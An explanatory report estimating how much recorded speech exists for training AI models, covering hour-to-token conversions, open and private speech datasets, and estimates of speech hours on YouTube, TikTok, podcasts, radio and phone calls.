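# How much speech and audio data exists for training AI models

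## How is speech data counted?

AI models learn from recorded speech in two ways. Some train on the sound itself. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software learns to turn recordings into text, and speech generators learn to produce a voice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually get speech as ASR transcripts, which are added to the web pages, books and computer code in their training text.

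Interest in transcripts comes largely from a worry that written text will run out. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, projected that language models would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Podcasts, broadcasts and online video contain a great many words that nobody has typed. Estimating how many requires converting units, because speech is usually measured in hours and text in words or tokens.

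### Hours and tokens

People who build speech datasets count hours because a recording's duration can be measured without transcribing it. Counting its words requires a transcript, and its file size depends on compression. People who build text datasets count tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A token is usually a piece of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. Comparing a million hours of radio with a trillion tokens of web text therefore requires converting one unit into the other.

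In Epoch AI's database of notable AI systems, contributors record the size of a speech recogniser's training set in words, as they do for a language model, according to the *Epoch Database Guide*. Epoch AI's longer manual, *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, says this could mislead because a spoken word carries more information than a written one. A transcript leaves out accent, tone and hesitation. Developers who want to keep them can train on audio tokens, which are discrete codes for short slices of sound.

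### Four kinds of label

Hours also differ in what comes with them.

- **Labelled speech** has a transcript that people wrote or checked. It is the standard material for supervised recognition, in which a model's output is compared with the right answer, and for speech generation, which runs the same pairs in the other direction.
- **Weakly labelled speech** has text that somebody found alongside it online, such as subtitles of uneven quality. Developers use it for supervised recognition at a scale that paid transcribers could not match; OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, the best-known ASR model, on about 680,000 hours of it.
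- **Pseudo-labelled speech** has a transcript written by an ASR model. It serves to train further recognisers and speech generators, which may pick up the first model's mistakes.
- **Unlabelled speech** has no transcript. It goes into self-supervised pretraining, where the model hides parts of a recording from itself and learns to predict what is missing.

Unlabelled audio is far easier to find than labelled audio. *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons*, by the French company Pleias, describes the company's collection of European Parliament recordings, which has 385,291 unlabelled hours and 1,791 labelled ones. For its YouTube collection, Pleias judged YouTube's own transcripts "frequently faulty" and made new ones with ASR. An hour's category depends on the transcript that comes with it, so the same recording can count as unlabelled in one dataset and pseudo-labelled in another.

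### From hours to tokens

The conversion needs one line of arithmetic:

*text tokens = hours × speech share × 60 × words per minute ÷ words per token*

Speech share is the fraction of a collection's hours in which somebody is speaking, and the 60 turns hours into minutes.

In an estimate of all the text in the world, the blog Educating Silicon assumes 140 spoken words a minute and 0.75 words per token. At those values, one hour of continuous talk (a speech share of 1) contains 8,400 words, or 11,200 tokens, which is about three tokens a second. Epoch AI uses 150 words a minute and 0.8 words per token, which gives 9,000 words, or 11,250 tokens. The two results differ by less than half a percent only because Epoch AI assumes both faster speech and more words per token, and these differences nearly cancel out. Combining Epoch AI's speaking rate with Educating Silicon's 0.75 words per token would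 give 12,000 tokens.

Words per token is the less worrying of the two inputs. Villalobos and colleagues derived their ratio from a sample of web pages in which the average word, including its space, took up 5.5 bytes (a byte stores one English letter). One of the three tokenizers they tried averaged 4.4 characters per token, and dividing 4.4 by 5.5 gives 0.8 words per token. The other two averaged 4.2 characters, which would give 0.76.

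Speaking rate is less certain. Villalobos and colleagues put human speech at 100 to 160 words a minute, while *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning* uses 228 for English, from a study of people reading aloud. At 228 words a minute, an hour of speech yields 18,240 tokens, about 60% more than at 140. The same source uses 158 words a minute for Mandarin and a guess of one token per word, so an hour of Mandarin would be 9,480 tokens, about half the English figure.

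Errors in this arithmetic are easy to make and can be large. The manual's worked example is Deep Speech 2, a 2015 recogniser trained on 11,940 hours of English. The manual multiplies the hours by 820,800 to get 9.8 billion words, but 820,800 is the hourly rate of 13,680 words mistakenly multiplied by 60 again. The correct total is about 163 million words. Villalobos and colleagues make an error in the last step, converting an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens. They multiplied by 0.8 instead of dividing, which would have given about 7 tokens.

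### A test on real transcripts

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text for training language models in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). One of their thirty sources was speech. They hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish original speech under CC BY, a licence that lets anyone reuse a work with credit, and used Whisper to transcribe 1.1 million videos, totalling more than 470,000 hours. The transcripts took up 21.5 gigabytes, or 18.6 gigabytes after filtering for language, length and toxicity. The paper lists the filtered transcripts as 4.7 billion tokens in its training mixture.

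That is 10,000 tokens an hour, 11% short of the formula's 11,200. Filtering, rather than silence or music, accounts for the whole shortfall. The 4.7 billion figure is calculated from file size, as is the token figure for every source in the mixture, from patents to chat logs, by dividing the number of bytes by four. The same calculation gives 5.4 billion tokens for the unfiltered 21.5 gigabytes, or 11,400 an hour, which is very close to the formula. Dividing the unfiltered size by 5.5 bytes per word instead gives 3.9 billion words, which is 8,300 an hour or 139 a minute.

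The match is a little closer than it should be, because the figure of 11,200 assumes continuous speech, and even a lecture video has a title sequence and pauses. If people spoke for 85% of the running time, they must have spoken at about 163 words a minute to average 139 overall. The test supports only the product of speech share and speaking rate, not either one separately. Some of the raw transcripts are also in other languages, and scripts that need two or three bytes per letter inflate any count based on file size.

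Three other corpora have actual word counts. *The Spotify Podcast Dataset* (2020) covers 100,000 episodes, which average 31.6 minutes and 5,728 words. *RadioTalk* (2019) has 2.8 billion words from 284,000 hours of American talk radio. The GDELT Project's post *Behind The Scenes* describes the largest corpus, 2.45 million hours of television news from 50 countries, which Google's ASR model Chirp transcribed into 14.18 billion words.

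| Corpus | Words per minute of recording | Words per hour | Tokens per hour at 0.75 words per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Spotify Podcast Dataset* | 181 | 10,900 | 14,500 |
| *RadioTalk* | 164 | 9,900 | 13,100 |
| Kandpal and colleagues, before filtering | 139 | 8,300 | 11,100 |
| GDELT Project | 96 | 5,800 | 7,700 |

These rates are averages over the whole recording, including gaps, yet the podcasts and talk radio still exceed the 160 words a minute that Villalobos and colleagues give as the top of the human range. A rate of 140 words a minute looks low for English talk shows but is high for world television, even after allowing for silence. The GDELT Project measured the speech share directly and found at least one recognisable word in 77.8% of all seconds, with a rate of about 124 words a minute within those seconds. With the measured speech share and 140 words a minute, the formula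 gives 16 billion words, 13% more than Chirp transcribed.

The television corpus also shows how imprecise the conversion to tokens becomes outside English. Its transcripts contain 14.18 billion words, or 19 billion tokens at 0.75 words per token. They take up 111.3 gigabytes, which gives 28 billion tokens at four bytes per token, the rule that Kandpal and colleagues used.

### Raw hours and hours of speech

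Broadcast archives contain a lot besides speech, and much of their content is repeated. The clearest example is France's national radio and television archive, the Institut National de l'Audiovisuel (INA). *Pantagruel* (Le, Pelloin et al., 2026), a project to train French speech and text models, gathered 473,000 hours of recordings from INA. They came from 113 channels, dated from 1940 to 2022, and included news, documentaries, adverts, films, music, cartoons and sport.

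Le and colleagues first removed duplicate audio. Their software converted the recordings into series of fingerprints, which are compact summaries of how each stretch sounds. Wherever four or more fingerprints in a row matched another recording, it kept one copy and discarded the rest. They used the same tool to remove broadcasts that researchers use to test French speech recognition, since a model should not be trained on its test data. The two steps removed 154,000 hours, about a third of the total. From the remaining 319,000 hours, they drew 12 million random 30-second clips, or 100,000 hours, and used them for self-supervised pretraining.

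The INA audio was judged to be 75% speech. If that share holds for everything left after the removals, the original 473,000 hours contain about 239,000 hours of distinct, usable speech. Using 473,000 hours and a speech share of 1 in the formula would overstate the amount of text by a factor of about two. The speech share corrects only for music and silence. Repeats have to be removed before multiplying, because a rerun adds hours but no new text for a language model.

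### Existing, reachable and collected data

Estimates of how much speech exists can refer to different quantities. Villalobos and colleagues distinguish the data stock (everything of a given kind that exists) from the dataset size (what a developer trains on). For speech, the amount someone could obtain matters at least as much.

Much more radio speech has been broadcast than is available today. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that radio produces around 160 billion words of talk a year, assuming that there are 44,000 to 66,000 stations worldwide, that about 15% of radio is talk, and that a talk station makes ten hours of new material a day. (At 140 words a minute, those assumptions give 200 to 300 billion.) Ten years at the blog's rate would be 1.6 trillion words, if anyone had kept the recordings. The largest archives the blog could find, at the BBC and British Library and at the Internet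 Archive, hold a few million items in total, which it estimates at no more than a few billion words. Its final figure of 500 billion words is a guess at the combined total of many small archives.

How much speech data is available also depends on who is collecting it. Le and colleagues obtained their hours through a partnership with INA, several of whose staff co-wrote the paper, and another laboratory could not simply download the recordings. Licences matter too, as does how far a collector trusts them. Pleias and Kandpal and colleagues both drew on YouTube videos marked CC BY, but Kandpal's group declined to use the Pleias collection because of what they call license laundering, where someone reposts another person's work under an open licence without the right to do so. Kandpal's group collected 470,000 hours from channels they picked by hand, while Pleias reports a total of 1,094,136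 for its own collection.

More than half of even that total is a forecast. It combines 287,273 hours that are ready to download, 159,384 that Pleias is still processing, and "up to" 647,479 that it is still gathering. The company supplies automatic transcripts for 441,206 hours, close to the combined size of the two parts it already holds.

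## How many hours have been collected into training datasets?

In 2020 the largest open speech collection had 60,000 hours. By the end of 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi had reported a private collection of more than 100 million hours. Part of the increase comes from looser counting, since many newer totals include music, silence and repeated recordings.

### Audiobooks, parliaments and the web

The 60,000-hour collection, Libri-Light, came from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. Researchers at Facebook downloaded the English audiobooks, used software to find the speech in them, and released the recordings without transcripts for self-supervised pretraining. They also supplied up to ten hours of transcribed audio so that others could test how little transcribed speech a recogniser needs.

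VoxPopuli followed in 2021 with 400,000 unlabelled hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages. *The People's Speech* (Galvez, Diamos and colleagues, 2021) added 30,000 hours of labelled English from openly licensed audio found online with existing transcripts. This was large for a labelled dataset, but only about a thirteenth of the size of VoxPopuli.

OpenAI got past that limit in 2022 by accepting worse transcripts. It collected 680,000 weakly labelled hours to train Whisper. To detect transcripts produced by other ASR systems, it wrote rules that looked for signs such as missing punctuation or text all in capitals. It also used a language detector to check that the speech and the text were in the same language. OpenAI then cut the recordings into 30-second pieces, trained a first model, and manually inspected the sources where that model made the most errors. Of the 680,000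 hours, 117,000 were transcribed speech in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 were non-English speech with English translations.

A later version, Whisper large-v3 (2023), was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours of pseudo-labelled audio, which its predecessor had transcribed. Google's Universal Speech Model (USM), also from 2023, was trained mostly on 12 million hours of unlabelled YouTube audio in more than 300 languages. Neither OpenAI nor Google released its recordings. Le and colleagues cite Whisper and USM as examples of a scale that collections of French speech had yet to approach.

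### YODAS

YODAS (YouTube-Oriented Dataset of Audio and Speech) was an academic alternative to these private datasets. Its builders searched YouTube for keywords taken from Wikipedia in many languages. They kept only videos uploaded under a Creative Commons licence, then downloaded the audio and any subtitles.

Published sizes for YODAS range from 370,000 to 550,000 hours. The 2023 release has 86,400 hours with manual subtitles, 335,845 with automatic ones, and a third part with no subtitles. The two subtitled parts total 422,245 hours. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the size as "500K+ hours", which counts all three parts, and version 2 has 550,000. The figure of 370,000 seems to cover only the subtitled audio that users can download, though it is 12% below the total for those two parts. Researchers later removed audio with wrong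 language labels or subtitles that did not match the sound, which left 166,000 hours in 75 languages.

Chen, Takamichi and colleagues released the third version, *YODAS v3*, in September 2026. They gave each language its own keyword list, because the shared list of version 2 had favoured English and other widely used languages. They also searched for the newest uploads first, since YouTube's default ranking tends to return videos that already have many views, and skipped every video in version 2. They collected 1.4 million hours, but found duplicates after a conference had accepted the paper, which left 1.1 million hours from about 4 million videos.

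YODAS v3 covers 147 languages, and 73 of them have more than 5,000 hours each. English has about 17,000 hours, under 2% of the total. Manakul's group used about 165,000 hours of English from the earlier YODAS, so version 3 adds little for English. Version 3's language figures are unreliable because Chen and colleagues, to save computing time, relied on the locale that YouTube attaches to each video instead of running language detection on the audio. Arabic and Welsh have the most hours, at roughly 25,000 each. Welsh has fewer than a million speakers, so its tie with Arabic suggests that many of the labels are wrong.

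Only 3.7% of YODAS v3, or about 41,000 hours, has manual subtitles. The first release had more than twice as many hours with manual subtitles, though it was half the size. Chen and colleagues suspect that uploaders stopped writing subtitles once YouTube's automatic ones became good enough. Nearly all of the dataset is pseudo-labelled, although they call it weakly labelled.

Chen and colleagues tested whether that output is good enough to use as it is, with 4,500 hours of English and about 100 hours of each of six other languages. They scored how well each clip's subtitles matched its audio, then trained speech recognisers on all the clips and on sets without the worst-scoring 10%, 20% or 30%. On recordings from Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, the recogniser trained on all the clips made the fewest errors in six of the seven languages. In French, it got 17.2% of words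 wrong, against 21.8% for the recogniser trained without the worst 30%. The exception was English, where removing the worst 10% lowered the error rate from 15.9% to 15.3%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that YODAS v3 is usable without cleaning, whereas version 2 needed heavy filtering to keep training runs from failing. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because English, the only language with plenty of data, was also the only one that gained from filtering. In the other six, dropping 30% of 100 hours left only 70, which may simply have been too little to train the recognisers well. The "unfiltered" clips had also already passed a language check.

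### Other open collections

The 2024 dataset Emilia has about 101,000 hours of spontaneous speech in six languages, transcribed by automatic speech recognition. *Introducing the Unsupervised People's Speech dataset*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a much larger collection of more than 1 million hours of audio from Archive.org, in the public domain or under an open licence. MLCommons ran a speech detector over this audio and found 821,412 hours of speech.

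That number is uncertain too. *Building Data Infrastructure for Low-Resource Languages* (Luger, Mosquera-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) gives 821,000 hours in its abstract but 736,036 in its body, for the same speech detector. Chen and colleagues list 740,000, which looks like the lower figure rounded. Even the lower figure may be too high, because when MLCommons used Whisper to identify the language of the audio that the detector had marked as speech, the third most common result was "no speech". MLCommons had also not finished looking for duplicates when it released the dataset.

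In November 2026, the German non-profit LAION published a larger pool of audio, containing speech and other sounds. In *LAION-AUDIO-XL*, Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues (2026) describe collecting it to train models that match sounds of every kind to written descriptions. They cut 32.66 million Creative Commons videos from YouTube into 1.18 billion clips, splitting them at silences. Links from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and hundreds of existing datasets brought the total to 1.48 billion.

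| Stage | Clips | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 1.48 billion | 9 to 10 million (estimate) |
| After removing silence, duplicates and test data | 1.28 billion | 8 to 9 million (estimate) |
| Selected for variety | 500 million | 3.35 million |
| Clips of 30 seconds or less (the final dataset) | 366 million | 1.39 million |

The two estimates assume that the original clips were about as long as the selected ones, which average 24 seconds.

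Wijngaard and colleagues made the last two cuts mainly to preserve rare sounds and improve training, rather than to remove bad recordings. They first removed some clips of common kinds of sound, of which speech was the most common. They then dropped the longer clips because their models learned better from short ones, with 3.5 times less computing. Speech made up 75.3% of the clips before selection and 44.8% in the final dataset. If speech clips are as long as the rest, the final dataset has about 620,000 hours of speech, and the pool it came from had around 6 million. LAION releases the pool's audio where the licence allows and provides only links for what it crawled itself, so outsiders cannot simply download the whole pool.

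*LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes an even larger LAION collection, with 13.5 million hours of video. The researchers extracted 1.3 billion video links from Common Crawl, tried to download 130 million and got 80 million videos. They chose links by platform, without requiring a Creative Commons licence, and 97.1% of the videos came from YouTube. Research institutions can obtain the files after accepting LAION's terms. Nobody has published how much of the collection is speech, and 13% of its videos are in the music category. If half the running time were speech, the collection would contain 6.75 million hours of it, more than all the open speech datasets combined.

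### Private collections

Chen and colleagues put nearly all open speech corpora combined at a little over 1 million hours in late 2024. They say the MLCommons release raised the total to roughly 2 million, which is true if all of its audio counts; counting only detected speech gives about 1.8 million. YODAS v3 brings the total to around 3 million.

Private collections are much larger. Kimi-Audio, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained on about 13 million hours of speech, music and other sounds. The reported totals for two newer models each exceed 100 million hours, but they measure different things.

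The first is Xiaomi's. According to *MiMo-Audio* (2025), the company pretrained its model on more than 100 million hours of speech from podcasts, audiobooks, news broadcasts, interviews and conference recordings. Its token counts allow a check. In the second stage of pretraining the model processed 2.4 trillion audio tokens, which Xiaomi counts at 6.25 per second of sound:

*2.4 trillion ÷ 6.25 ÷ 3,600 = 107 million hours*

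This agrees with the headline, but it measures how much audio the model processed. Xiaomi could have used the same recording for several tasks, such as transcribing speech and continuing it, so the number of distinct hours may be lower. Elsewhere, Xiaomi mentions "hundreds of millions of hours" of audio, presumably before filtering.

Alibaba's figure also includes video. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 100 million hours of "audio-visual" content but doesn't specify how much of it is speech. A better number for comparison is the 40 million hours of audio that the Qwen team used to train the audio encoder, which converts sound into a form the language model can process. The team's own speech recognition model transcribed all of it. Chinese and English each account for 35%, or 14 million hours.

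The gap between open and private data has widened. In 2022, Whisper's training set was 1.7 times the size of VoxPopuli. A year later, USM's was more than 20 times the size of YODAS, and Xiaomi's collection is about 90 times the size of YODAS v3. LAION-BVD would reduce that last ratio to about seven for researchers who can get access, if hours of video are counted.

It is less clear how much the gap matters. *CONVEXLLM* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to audio with fewer than 300,000 hours of data, including open datasets such as Emilia. The model scored 75.4 on VoiceBench, a test of spoken conversation and reasoning, against 70.3 for Kimi-Audio and 67.0 for MiMo-Audio. But it scored only 62.5% on a test of understanding speech, music and other sounds, against 76.6% for MiMo-Audio. The 300,000-hour figure also understates the total, because the model's audio encoder,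 Whisper large-v3, had already been trained on 5 million hours.

The table lists totals as developers or later papers give them. A dash means that no comparable figure is available here.

| Dataset or model | Year | Hours | Languages | Labels | Source | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libri-Light | 2020 | 60,000 | 1 | Unlabelled | LibriVox audiobooks | Open |
| VoxPopuli | 2021 | 400,000 | 23 | Unlabelled | European Parliament | Open |
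| The People's Speech | 2021 | 30,000 | 1 | Labelled | Openly licensed web audio | Open |
| Whisper | 2022 | 680,000 | 97 | Weakly labelled | Web | Private |
| USM | 2023 | 12 million | Over 300 | Unlabelled | YouTube | Private |
| YODAS (first release) | 2023 | Over 500,000 | Over 100 | Manual, automatic or no subtitles | Creative Commons YouTube | Open |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2023 | 5 million | About 100 | 1 million weakly labelled, 4 million pseudo-labelled | – | Private |
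| Emilia | 2024 | 101,000 | 6 | Pseudo-labelled | Web | Open, non-commercial |
| Unsupervised People's Speech | 2025 | Over 1 million (736,000 to 821,000 of speech) | At least 89 | Unlabelled | Archive.org | Open |
| Kimi-Audio | 2025 | About 13 million, all sounds | – | – | – | Private |
| MiMo-Audio | 2025 | Over 100 million | – | Mixed, with ASR transcripts | Podcasts, audiobooks, broadcasts | Private |
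| Qwen3.5-Omni (audio encoder) | 2026 | 40 million | Over 20 | Pseudo-labelled | – | Private |
| LAION-BVD | 2026 | 13.5 million, video | – | No transcripts | Mostly YouTube | Research institutions |
| YODAS v3 | 2026 | 1.1 million | 147 | 3.7% manual subtitles, the rest automatic | Creative Commons YouTube | Open |
| LAION-Audio-XL | 2026 | 1.39 million, all sounds | – | Descriptions of the sound | YouTube, Common Crawl, older datasets | Part audio, part links |

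### Why the sizes cannot be added

Adding up the hours column would count many recordings several times, because the datasets draw on a few shared sources. Libri-Light and the 51,000-hour transcribed dataset Multilingual LibriSpeech both consist of LibriVox audiobooks. The French part of Multilingual LibriSpeech is also in the 14,000-hour French collection that Le and colleagues used alongside their broadcast archive. LibriVox stores its recordings on Archive.org, so the same audiobooks may appear again in Unsupervised People's Speech. The European Parliament recordings that Pleias distributes are essentially the same as VoxPopuli.

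Creative Commons videos on YouTube are the most heavily shared source. YODAS, Pleias, the Common Pile and LAION-Audio-XL all use them, and LAION-BVD probably includes many of the same videos. Versions 2 and 3 of YODAS, however, list different videos, because Chen and colleagues kept the lists separate so that others could combine them. Together they contain 1.65 million hours, minus any duplicate uploads.

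Some datasets overlap in ways their names don't show. Manakul and colleagues list Emilia at 101,000 hours in total, yet say they used about 140,000 hours of English from it. They probably used an enlarged edition of Emilia that adds recordings from YODAS. They also trained on YODAS, so their mixture probably included some speech twice. Training mixtures for whole models have the same problem on a larger scale. Wijngaard and colleagues mention two recent models trained on 1 million and 1.1 million hours of audio, but both drew largely on public datasets, so neither adds much to the supply.

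There are also duplicates within each dataset. Removing them cut YODAS v3 by 21%, and Le and colleagues lost a third of their French archive to duplicates and test material. Wijngaard and colleagues discarded 170 million clips, about 12% of those they checked. Most were exact copies, with the same duration and identical sound data. They found another 1.2 million by comparing acoustic fingerprints and 18.2 million by using a model to look for clips that sounded alike. These percentages depend on the search method as well as the recordings, so a low one may only reflect a less thorough search.

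The remaining hours still differ in value. Manakul and colleagues compared Multilingual LibriSpeech, YODAS and Emilia as training data for the same model. Multilingual LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobooks and is the most carefully prepared of the three, gave by far the worst speech recognition, with an error rate of 92.6%. The researchers attribute this to transcripts without capitals or punctuation, and to clips that were all 10 to 20 seconds long.

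Counting only one collection from each source gives a safer total for open speech of about 2.8 million hours: 1.65 million from YouTube (YODAS versions 2 and 3), about 740,000 from Archive.org (Unsupervised People's Speech), and 400,000 from the European Parliament (VoxPopuli). This total still includes the music and silence in the YouTube videos.

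## How many hours of speech exist online?

By the end of 2025, public recordings online probably held between 0.7 and 2 billion hours of speech, more than half of it on YouTube. The range is wide because researchers have barely measured how much speech online videos contain, though they know roughly how many exist and how long they are. Xiaomi's private collection of about 100 million hours would equal about 5% to 14% of the public total.

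### Counting YouTube's videos

YouTube publishes only rounded figures. On its press page, it reports more than 20 billion uploads as of April 2025 and over 20 million new ones a day. Independent researchers estimate the total by guessing video addresses and checking how many exist.

Every YouTube video has an 11-character ID, and there are 2^64 possible IDs, or about 18.4 quintillion. If YouTube assigns IDs at random, multiplying the share of random guesses that match a video by the number of possible IDs gives an estimate of the number of videos. Zuckerman compares this to dialling random phone numbers in *How big is YouTube?*. An American area code has 10 million possible numbers, so if one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 numbers are in use.

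McGrady, Zheng and colleagues applied the method in late 2022 for *Dialing for Videos* (2023). Two quirks of YouTube's search made it practical, according to the blog societas.online. The search ignores capitalization in all but the last character, so one guess can cover up to 1,024 IDs, and it accepts 32 guesses per query, which let the researchers test about 32,000 IDs at a time. Even so, 1.87 billion IDs failed for every video they found, according to TechSpot. Dividing the 18.4 quintillion possible IDs by 1.87 billion gives 9.8 billion videos, which matches the published estimate. The sample of 10,016 videos was large enough that chance alone would rarely shift the total by more than 2%.

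The researchers then used this sample to check a faster method from 2011, which relies on how YouTube's search handles IDs containing a hyphen. The two methods produced similar samples, but the faster one takes a few hours instead of months. The group publishes its results on the website TubeStats. Its count for June 2024 was nearly 15 billion videos, and Educating Silicon uses 14.7 billion. Both figures cover only public videos, because YouTube's search doesn't return private or unlisted ones.

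### From videos to hours

Educating Silicon gives the average length of a YouTube video as 615 seconds, which leads to this total:

*14.7 billion videos × 615 seconds ÷ 3,600 = 2.5 billion hours*

The research firm Omdia estimates that YouTube had 29 billion videos in December 2025, with a combined length of 280,000 years, according to IBC, a trade publication for broadcasters. That is 2.45 billion hours, or about 305 seconds per video. If this estimate and the previous one are both correct, the number of videos would have doubled in 18 months while their total length barely changed.

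The doubling itself is believable. Omdia's figures, as Cyprus Mail reports them, seem to mean that people uploaded a quarter of all YouTube videos in the first ten months of 2025. That would be about 24 million a day, a little above the rate that YouTube discloses. Eighteen months at that pace would add 13 billion videos to the 14.7 billion, making about 28 billion.

The hours are flat mostly because of a mismatch in the first calculation. The average of 615 seconds appears to belong to the late-2022 sample, since societas.online lists it among that sample's results, mislabeled as the median. Educating Silicon multiplied it by a count from 2024, but the videos uploaded in between were much shorter. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) found that videos uploaded in 2023 averaged from 145 seconds in Hindi to 460 seconds in English, with Spanish and Russian in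 between.

Recalculating with matching dates gives a lower starting point. At the end of 2022, 9.8 billion videos of 615 seconds made 1.7 billion hours. Another 4.9 billion videos by mid-2024, at 145 to 460 seconds each, would have brought the total to between 1.9 and 2.3 billion. A common estimate, repeated in Science World's *Numbers in the News*, is that people upload 500 hours of video a minute, or 263 million hours a year. Adding 18 months at that rate gives 2.3 to 2.7 billion hours at the end of 2025, a range that includes Omdia's figure of 2.45 billion.

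So the hours grew, but much more slowly than the number of videos. Omdia attributes most of the growth to Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, which now make up over 90% of new uploads. IBC's report does not explain how Omdia measured either number, so Omdia's estimate is weaker evidence than a published random sample. The two 2.5-billion figures are close by coincidence, though the total for the end of 2025 looks about right.

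### How much of YouTube is speech?

The best evidence comes from people who watched about 1,000 of the random videos from 2022 and noted what was in them. Nearly 97% had sound. About 41% were entirely or almost entirely music, 54% had spoken language in the first minute, and 18% showed someone talking to the camera. Almost 30% were about video games, according to *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, a summary of the study. Some of those had a player's commentary, others only game sounds.

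Educating Silicon assumes that 25% of videos contain useful speech, a guess between the measured shares of 18% and 54%. Applying 25% to the 2.45 billion hours gives about 610 million hours of speech, while the measured shares give 450 million and 1.3 billion hours.

All three figures use a share of videos in place of a share of hours, and on YouTube the two can be very different. The median video in the 2022 sample lasted 64 seconds, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*, so the shorter half of all videos held at most 5% of the running time. The 3.9% of videos that lasted an hour or more held at least 23%. Speech could fill well over half of YouTube's hours if those long videos are mostly lectures, meetings and interviews, but far less if they are mostly music mixes and silent game footage. The coders' results can't show which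 is true, because only about 40 of their 1,000 videos would have been that long.

LAION's audio pool, most of which came from Creative Commons videos on YouTube, suggests that the share of speech is high. Its builders cut whole videos into short clips, so longer videos contributed more clips, and 75% of the clips were speech. But people who choose an open licence may be more likely than the average user to upload talks and lessons. Clips counted as speech can also contain pauses.

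Differences in video length distort comparisons between languages too. *5 Main Takeaways* estimates that 10.5% of videos with a detectable language are in Hindi and 8% in Spanish, but the average Hindi video lasts 196 seconds and the average Spanish one 591, so Spanish probably has more than twice as many hours. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman connect the short Hindi videos to India's 2020 ban on TikTok, which sent makers of short videos to YouTube. The language shares also depend heavily on the software used to detect languages. The tool used for the 2022 sample ranked Welsh fourth on YouTube and Latin sixth, and the group later switched to Whisper.

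### TikTok

TikTok's IDs are easier to guess because they contain the time of posting. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) found that the first half of each ID records the second and the next part records the millisecond. The remaining digits followed only 504 patterns in the posts they had studied, so the researchers tried all 504 for every millisecond between 5 and 6 p.m. UTC on 10 April 2024, about 1.8 billion addresses in total. A cluster of cheap Raspberry Pi computers took five months to make these requests and a smaller set covering one minute of every hour that day.

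Steel and colleagues estimate that the method finds more than 99% of posts. TikTok returns different errors for removed posts and posts that never existed, so they could also count the removed ones. People had created about 12 million posts in that hour, of which 5.2 million were still available. The available videos lasted 20.7 seconds on average. From the one-minute samples, they estimate 269 million posts for the whole day.

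Educating Silicon made its TikTok estimate without these measurements. It extrapolated from TikTok's own disclosures, which put the total at 163 billion videos between July 2020 and December 2023, to 250 billion since the platform began. It assumed an average length of 35 to 40 seconds. At 35 seconds, the 250 billion videos would last 2.4 billion hours, nearly as long as everything on YouTube. At the measured 20.7 seconds, they would last 1.4 billion hours, and if only 43% are still available, as in the April sample, about 600 million hours remain.

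The total has grown since then. At the April 2024 rate, people post about 560 million hours to TikTok a year, and about 240 million of those would stay available, almost as much as YouTube gains annually. TikTok would then have about 1 billion available hours by the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because it assumes that posts throughout the platform's history had the same average length and survival rate as posts from a single hour.

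No comparable study has measured how much of TikTok is speech. Steel and colleagues sorted the videos by topic and found that people talking directly to the camera were one of the largest groups, but they did not analyse the sound. Educating Silicon uses YouTube's 18% for TikTok. Using YouTube's 18% and 54% as lower and upper limits gives 180 to 530 million hours of speech.

Some of the newer material is also synthetic, which can add hours of speech that no person wrote or spoke. On TikTok, 0.5% of posts that day carried the platform's label for AI-generated content, and Steel and colleagues found more AI-generated posts without a label. Omdia lists AI-generated content among the reasons for YouTube's growth.

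### Podcasts, radio, television and phone calls

Podcasts are nearly all talk, but there are far fewer hours of them. Educating Silicon found a tracking site that listed 94 million episodes on Apple's service in 2024, rounded this up to 100 million, and assumed 40 minutes each:

*100 million episodes × 40 minutes ÷ 60 = 67 million hours*

Other sites list up to 150 million episodes, which would total 100 million hours. But episodes in the Spotify dataset average only 31.6 minutes, and at that length 100 million episodes would total 53 million hours. Some of these hours are also on YouTube, where video podcasts account for 5% of viewing time, according to Omdia.

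Educating Silicon's assumptions about radio (the number of stations, the share of talk and the daily hours of new material) convert to hours as follows:

*44,000 to 66,000 × 0.15 × 10 hours × 365 days = 24 to 36 million hours a year*

The blog gives its own total in words, equivalent to only 19 million hours. The 15% and the ten hours are both guesses, so the larger range isn't much more reliable.

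Most of that radio is gone. The blog's guess for accessible archives works out to 60 million hours, about as much new talk radio as the world produces in two years.

Educating Silicon estimates that television archives contain 50 billion words, or 6 million hours, which may be too low. The GDELT Project's collection of television news, at 2.45 million hours, is already 40% of that size. It also contains more words than the 10 billion that Educating Silicon estimates for fifty years of British television. Television archives would still have to be a hundred times larger than the estimate to be significant compared with YouTube. British broadcasters make about 27,000 hours of domestic programmes a year, and YouTube users upload that much in under an hour.

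Phone calls contain an enormous amount of speech, but almost none of it is recorded. Educating Silicon cites estimates of 13.5 billion calls a day and assumes one minute of speech per call, which makes 225 million hours a day. Eleven days of calls would match the running time of everything on YouTube. The only large-scale recording it identifies is by intelligence agencies. From 2011, the US National Security Agency kept 30 days of calls from all of the Bahamas and Afghanistan.

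| Source | Hours of recordings | Hours of speech | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, end of 2025 | 2.3 to 2.7 billion | 0.45 to 1.3 billion | Count and length measured to 2024, then extrapolated; speech share measured for videos, guessed for hours |
| TikTok, end of 2025 | About 1 billion still available | 0.2 to 0.5 billion | Count disclosed, then extrapolated; length measured for one hour; speech share guessed |
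| Podcasts, 2024 | 53 to 100 million | Nearly all | Count from tracking sites; length measured on a sample or guessed |
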